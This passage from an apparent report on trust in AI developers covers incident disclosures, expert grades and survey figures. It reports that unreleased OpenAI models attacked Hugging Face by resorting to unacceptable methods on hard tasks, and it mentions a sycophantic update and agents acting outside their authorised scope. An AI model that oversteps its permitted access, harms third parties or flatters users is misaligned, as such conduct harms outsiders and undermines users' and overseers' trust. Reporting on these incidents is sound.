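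Businesses have more reason to be strict. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that 53% of enterprises named privacy and security as top barriers to adopting AI in an early 2026 survey of 820 decision-makers. A company can read an agent's logs and see whether it deleted a file or opened the wrong account. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments had similar feedback, and they stopped following an assistant once they could see that it was wrong. Customers are therefore more likely to reward a developer for keeping agents within their authorised scope than for reducing flattery.

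### What developers disclose after an incident

Informed readers notice how well a company explains itself. Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement on the sycophantic update "relatively thin". He was delighted by the longer account that followed days later, which admitted more mistakes, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. The second statement improved his opinion of the company.

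Frequent disclosure does not guarantee a good reception. After its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published updates in July, August and September 2026 on one page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It first treated the attack mainly as a security failure, then concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. In *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026) accused the company of stalling and objected that it called attacks "interactions". A company that publishes while it is still investigating will have to revise its account, and suspicious readers may mistake an honest revision for a reluctant admission.

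OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra got a warmer response. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects scientists' comments to journalists on 29 September. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release after poor safety results. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody, he said, would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail.

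The scientists invited to comment did not take the decision as proof that OpenAI could police itself. Barez wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company made the decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not remove the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the move one small step and asked for regulation led by governments. A few invited comments can't represent scientists in general, but they suggest that scientists can credit a company for restraint and still want outside checks on it.

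Only 13% of adults in Morning Consult's May 2026 survey agreed that AI companies respond quickly when their products cause harm, and the same share agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks. Openness can also hurt a developer, as when the Raines' lawyers used figures from OpenAI's own system card against the company.

### Expert grades and investors

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades for nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven researchers and governance specialists assessed each company on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The choice of indicators reflects the institute's campaigning on large-scale risks. One of the six subjects is existential safety, and the assessment also includes whether each company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The grade for current harms is closer to behavioural safety,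 though it also covers privacy and military use.

The table shows these grades alongside Morning Consult's figures and the results of a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, which The Next Web (2026) reported.

| Developer | Adults who have used its chatbot | Change in net trust, year to April 2026 | Overall grade | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 44% | −2.2 | C | C |
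| Google | 24% | +6.0 | C | C |
| Meta | 14% | −5.0 | D+ | D− |
| xAI | 8% | −5.5 | F | F |
| Anthropic | 6% | +1.4 | C+ | B− |

The experts and the public agree about xAI, but OpenAI's and Google's trust scores moved in opposite directions even though the two companies have the same grades. Anthropic has the best grades and the fewest users. xAI's overall grade fell from a D the previous winter, and the new edition added an indicator on major incidents and how companies respond to them. The panel's individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the Grok images contributed to the fall.

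Investors' trust is harder to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not publicly traded when their models caused the incidents described here. Google and Microsoft were, but their share prices depend on much larger businesses, so a fall on the day of a chatbot scandal would be hard to interpret. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in late 2025, when it faced five wrongful-death suits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Investors evidently expected the company to make enough money to outweigh the legal risk, but that doesn't mean they thought its models were safe.
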